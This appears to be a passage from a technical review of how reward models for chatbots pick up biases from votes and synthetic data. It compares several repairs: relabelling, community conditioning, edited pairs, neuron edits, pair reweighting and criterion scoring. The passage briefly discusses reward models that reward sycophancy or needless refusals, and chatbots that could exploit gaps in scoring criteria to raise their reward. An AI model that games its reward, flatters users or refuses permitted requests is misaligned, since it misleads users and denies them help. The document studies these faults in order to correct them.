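Rosset and colleagues added five kinds of artificial comparison to the upvote data one at a time, training a new 220-million-parameter model after each. The upvotes and related-question answers covered 905,000 questions, while each kind of comparison written by ChatGPT covered only 35,000 to 69,000.

Each row of the table includes all the comparisons in the rows above it. The second column gives the mean reciprocal rank of the most upvoted answer among answers to related questions. The last column gives agreement with human judges on the difficult research questions.

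| Comparisons added | Ranking | Relevant over irrelevant evidence | Open-book over closed-book | Merged over most upvoted answer | Agreement with judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (upvotes only) | 0.312 | 30.9% | 70.0% | 25.7% | 38.3% |
| Related-question answers | 0.643 | 52.8% | 77.7% | 47.0% | 34.2% |
| Open-book answers | 0.655 | 82.3% | 76.4% | 66.3% | 56.5% |
| Believable false answers | 0.653 | 76.0% | 71.3% | 58.2% | – |
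| Relevant and irrelevant evidence | 0.658 | 91.4% | 55.1% | 59.7% | 65.9% |
| Merged answers | 0.646 | 92.8% | 53.4% | 97.4% | 66.8% |

Using answers to related questions as wrong answers in training doubled the ranking score, and later additions improved it little. Some of the gain probably arose because the test contains the same kind of wrong answer. But the score also rose from 0.11 to 0.55 on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum outside the training data. The lack of off-topic answers in the original training data therefore explains most of the failure to recognise relevance.

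It does not explain the reversed ranking on research questions, where agreement with the judges fell. The new model still ranked text-davinci-003 first and GPT-4's closed-book answers last. The margin of error with roughly 2,000 judged pairs is about 2 points, so the choice of pairs probably did not cause the fall. A second training run might not repeat it, though.

Agreement first rose above 50% when the team added open-book answers, but it is unclear which pairs they used. The paper defines these pairs as an open-book answer beating a closed-book one, but the team's 70% rule for agreement with annotators should have excluded them. Open-book answers paired with related-question answers or with the least upvoted human answers would have met the rule.

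The results suggest that the team did remove the pairs comparing open-book with closed-book answers. Training on relevant and irrelevant evidence raised accuracy on the corresponding test by 15 points, and training on merged answers raised it by 38 points on theirs. But adding the "open-book" comparisons lowered accuracy on open-book versus closed-book answers from 77.7% to 76.4%.

If the team did remove them, ChatGPT wrote the winner in each remaining open-book pair and a person wrote the loser. A model trained on such pairs learns at least as much about machine writing as about evidence. The jump from 52.8% to 82.3% on the relevant-evidence test is consistent with this, because ChatGPT wrote that test's winning answers in the same way. The model's accuracy on that test was only 54.5% when it could see the relevant passages, though seeing them should help a model that has learned to favor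 supported answers.

The gain in agreement therefore supports the diagnosis that the upvote-only model's training data lacked good machine writing. The new model did not simply reward ChatGPT's style, since ChatGPT's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.35 to 0.31, while GPT-4's closed-book answers rose from 0.18 to 0.47.

Adding believable false answers seems to have done harm. The mean reciprocal rank of GPT-4's closed-book answers fell back to 0.32, and that of text-davinci-003 rose from 0.24 to 0.41. A small model stores few facts, so it may have learned to penalize fluent, detailed text instead of false claims. Rosset and colleagues did not report how often it then ranked a true answer above a false one.

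The comparisons of relevant with irrelevant evidence are the best test of whether a reward model can learn to use sources. They included both web passages and answers written from them. Accuracy on the relevant-evidence test rose to 91.4%, or 98.4% when the input included the relevant passages. Style may explain part of the 91.4%, but not the gain from adding the passages, because the answers stayed the same. The model also became better than keyword matching at ranking passages, scoring 0.250 against 0.184.

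The same addition reduced the preference for open-book over closed-book answers to 55.1%, and the last one reduced it to 53.4%. The annotators also preferred open-book answers only slightly, so this drop may not be an unwanted side effect. When the full model was given the passages, it chose the open-book answer 79.0% of the time. It is reasonable for a model to be nearly indifferent to citations it cannot check and to favour them when it can. The 7-billion-parameter version did not show this pattern, choosing the open-book answer 74.3% of the time without the passages and 72.1% with them.

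Merged answers raised agreement by 0.9 points, which is within the margin of error. They also overcorrected the small model, which then chose the merged answer 97.4% of the time, compared with 80.3% for annotators. The full model's agreement was 66.8% and GPT-4's was 65.4%, a difference that is also too small to establish which is better.

Each addition built on the previous ones, so its measured effect may depend on the order in which they were added. Leaving out one kind of comparison at a time, with several training runs per omission, would give a more reliable estimate of what each kind contributes.

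### Do AI-written comparisons bring in the AI's tastes?

The merged answers show that a chatbot's style can enter through the answers it writes. The research questions could not reveal this bias because chatbots wrote every answer.

A chatbot can also pass on its preferences when it judges answers, but the evidence for this is mixed. GPT-4 favoured ChatGPT's writing less than the annotators did, choosing the most upvoted human answer over ChatGPT's closed-book answer 52.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for annotators. Using GPT-4's scores to set the margins also removed much of the 7-billion-parameter model's excessive preference for merged answers. But it raised the model's preference for open-book answers from 74.3% to 81.3%, further from the annotators' 57.4%. GPT-4 had also preferred open-book answers more often than the annotators did.

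Fein and colleagues looked for such preferences in five finished reward models. For 4,800 chatbot answers, they measured how much more probable each text was under one language model than under a group of others, then correlated this with the reward scores. The correlation averaged about 0.1 in magnitude but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models, so the reward models favoured or disfavoured the styles of particular language models. Some of those styles may belong to better answers, so the correlation does not measure bias alone.

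### Changing the labels

Relabelling gives clearer evidence about votes because it changes the labels and leaves the answers the same. Movva and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on arena votes, and it scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. They then used the refusal feature they had found in the votes to select up to 1,000 pairs in which one answer refused and the other usually supplied unsafe content. A new model trained after they reversed those labels scored 46.2%.

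The gain is 37 percentage points, and scores on the other subjects changed by no more than the margin of error. This is strong evidence that the votes caused much of the fault. The repaired model still gets more than half the safety questions wrong. A developer should also check whether it now rewards needless refusals, which was a side effect of the similar correction by Peng and colleagues.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse by adding a bias to the labels. They used questions in which a chatbot recommended one of two jobs, and reversed a varying share of the preferences for recommendations that went against gender stereotypes. They fitted ordinary reward models to these labels, used each model to select answers, and trained chatbots on those answers. The more labels they reversed, the more often the chatbots followed the stereotypes.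 The bias also spread to film recommendations, although the researchers had altered only the labels about jobs.

Relabelling requires someone to decide that the voters were wrong. That decision is easy to defend when the voters rewarded instructions for a crime, but harder when they preferred a joke or a list.

### Telling the model which community voted

Communities can disagree without either side being wrong. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit voters favoured answers that took a critical stance and stressed harmful consequences, while annotators in the Community Alignment project disfavoured them. A developer who mixes data from different communities can add the community's name $c$ to the input, so that the score becomes $r_\theta(x, y, c)$.

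Suppose 60% of one community and 40% of another prefer an informal answer to a formal one. A reward model trained on equal amounts of data from each, without the community's name in its input, learns to score the two answers equally, which is wrong for both communities. If the input includes the name, the model can learn to score the informal answer 0.41 points higher in the first community and the formal answer 0.41 points higher in the second. But if 60% of both communities prefer the longer answer, the model scores it 0.41 points higher in each, with or without the name. A developer who includes the name must also decide which community's scores to use when training a chatbot.

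Movva and colleagues tested a related idea with individual annotators in Community Alignment. Most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The researchers gave each frequent annotator a separate weight for this feature and kept all other weights the same for everyone. With 16 conversations per person, predictions of the remaining choices improved by 1.1% on the AUC measure. The gain is small, but it came from a single feature. The researchers chose that feature partly because personalising it carries little risk, whereas letting the model adapt to each user's politics could create an echo chamber.

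Disagreement between communities is unlikely to explain the upvote-only model's faults in handling evidence. The model's training data came from 159 sites with different readers, and a developer could test for this effect by adding the site's name to the input. But the name would not add off-topic answers to the data, and these are rare across the network.

### Training on edited pairs

To teach reward models that a surface feature such as jargon does not make an answer better, Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. They then trained the models further on the edited pairs and some ordinary arena votes.

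Conflicts with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and scores on the original RewardBench barely changed. Conflicts fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. They rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

The design of the pairs explains the uneven results. The added feature appears only in losing answers, so the model learns to penalise it everywhere. This helps if the model favoured the feature more than people did, as with jargon and vagueness. But the models had already favoured structure only as often as people did overall, and sycophancy less often, so for those two features the penalty overcorrected.

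The method also corrected the models' average preferences better than their individual choices. The average gap between how often models and people chose the edited version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, but conflicts on individual pairs fell by less than a fifth. A model can learn to favour jargon less without learning when jargon is useful. GPT-4o also wrote the test edits, so some of the improvement may come from recognising its editing style.

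A gentler method would add pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the feature and train the reward model to score them equally. *Patterning in Practice* cites a proof that, in a simplified mathematical setting, this reduces reliance on the feature without harming what the reward model learns about quality.

### Removing a bias inside the model

Retraining is unnecessary if a developer can find the bias in the reward model's internal state, the list of numbers $h$ from which the last layer calculates the score. Fein and colleagues took the average state for answers with a feature, such as hedging, and subtracted the average for answers without it. They scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction $p$, then removed that direction from every state:

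$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

Here $p \cdot h$ measures how far the state lies along the direction, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that component to remove. If the last layer is linear, with weights $w$, the score falls by $\alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$, so the correction is large only when an answer shows the feature strongly and the model rewards or penalises that feature strongly.

The method worked for length, expressions of doubt and position in a list. In a test with 64 answers to each mathematics question, correcting for length reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007 and raised the accuracy of the highest-scoring answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. The length correction also lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Removing the bias therefore did little harm, but it only slightly improved the models' ability to recognise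 correct solutions.

The repair failed for sycophancy because Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. The model apparently represents agreement and correctness in overlapping ways, as would be natural after training on data where users are often right. Removing too much can also destroy useful information about uncertainty. In one Llama-based model, the correlation between its preferred level of stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.350 to 0.129 when the repair was applied at full strength, but was 0.353 at half strength.

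In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) found the individual neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with an answer's length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the question's wording, exclamation marks or bold text. When scoring an answer, they replaced each of these neurons' activity with its median value. They edited fewer than 2% of the neurons in two small reward models.

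This correction avoided the large losses of simpler ones but usually achieved little. For one of the two models, FsfairX, overall accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 86.7% to 86.8%. Subtracting 0.001 points per character from each answer's score raised overall accuracy to 89.7% but lowered it on pairs where the better answer was longer.

The results also differed when the researchers used FsfairX's scores to choose training answers for a chatbot. Editing neurons raised the chatbot's win rate from 49.7% to 51.2%, while the length penalty lowered it to 46.9% and shortened its answers by about a fifth. When the win rate was adjusted for length, the penalty did better, at 44.0% against 39.5% for editing neurons. A language model judged the answers in both comparisons, so the choice between the repairs depends partly on how much of that model's tendency to favor longer answers is justified.

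### Reweighting the training pairs

*Patterning in Practice* looks for the source of the bias in individual training pairs. Its authors took a trained 9-billion-parameter reward model and sampled many slightly altered versions of it. If versions that did better on a particular training pair also did better on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve the hard score. From such relationships they calculated a weight $\rho_j$ for each of 74,508 pairs and retrained the model to minimise

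$$\frac{\sum_j \rho_j\,\ell_j}{\sum_j \rho_j},$$

where $\ell_j$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on pair $j$. For the 5.3% of pairs with negative weights, they swapped the winner and loser and used the weight's size.

The table compares this with the corrections Shinoda and colleagues tested on FsfairX. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the better answer has the plainer style. The regression estimates how much of each score depends on length and subtracts that amount.

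| Repair | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, unrepaired | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Regression on length | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Edited neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| 9-billion-parameter model, unrepaired | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Reweighting, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
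| Reweighting, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% |

A preference for elaborate answers had inflated the easy score, so a drop in that score does not always mean the model got worse. However, the regression overcorrected and left FsfairX favouring plain answers. In the normal comparisons, where style gives little help, no repair changed accuracy by more than 1.6 points. The repairs changed how much the models relied on style but barely improved their ability to recognise the better answer.

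Reweighting with three targets, one for each level of difficulty, also caused a new fault. On harmless requests that a chatbot should answer, accuracy in the easy comparisons fell by 44.1 points. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the losing answer was a short refusal and the winner was at least twice as long. The method had reduced the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. Resetting their weights to 1 and retraining the model reduced the drop to 13.3 points and preserved the gain on hard comparisons.

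The same labels had taught the model both to favour long answers and not to reward needless refusals, so discarding pairs with long winners would also remove useful training data. Setting 15 targets, one for each level of difficulty in five categories, nearly eliminated the fault on harmless requests, but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

Calculating the weights took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, plus a full retraining for each set of targets. Reusing the three-target weights on related models raised the hard score by 16.0 points at 2 billion parameters and 13.6 at 27 billion. On a Llama model, the gain was only 2.8 points. The training pairs contribute to the bias, but their effect also depends on the starting model. RM-Bench supplied both the targets and the main test, so these gains may overstate the improvement on new questions.

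### Scoring separate criteria

A single score can hide what it rewards. Gaebler and colleagues instead had a language model grade each answer on many separate criteria and calculated

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y),$$

where $s_k$ is the grade on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. They derived 329 criteria from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and used 89 of them in the experiments. They estimated the weights from language models' rankings of answers, not from community votes.

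The researchers could immediately see a fault in the weights fitted to Gemma's rankings, which rewarded sycophancy even though the constitution that guided those rankings discourages it. When they penalised sycophancy instead, the trained chatbots' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user said they liked it. The improvement extended to arguments, which the training had not included.

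The criteria also limited what the reward model could learn from biased labels. In the gender-stereotype experiment, one criterion measured whether a chatbot treated men and women differently, but none recorded whether a recommendation favoured men or women. The reward model therefore had no direct way to learn the stereotype, and reversing more labels had little effect on the chatbot.

This method could be applied to community votes to score the number of citations separately from whether they support the claims. If the weights learned from votes were 0.3 for number and zero for support, a developer could see the problem and change both. However, the grader would need to read the cited pages, and its mistakes would affect the reward. Grading dozens of criteria for every answer also takes more computation than calculating one score.

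A chatbot could still exploit anything the criteria omit. Gaebler and colleagues selected the best answers from fixed sets and trained chatbots on those answers, so they did not test how well the criteria work when a chatbot keeps generating new answers to raise its score.
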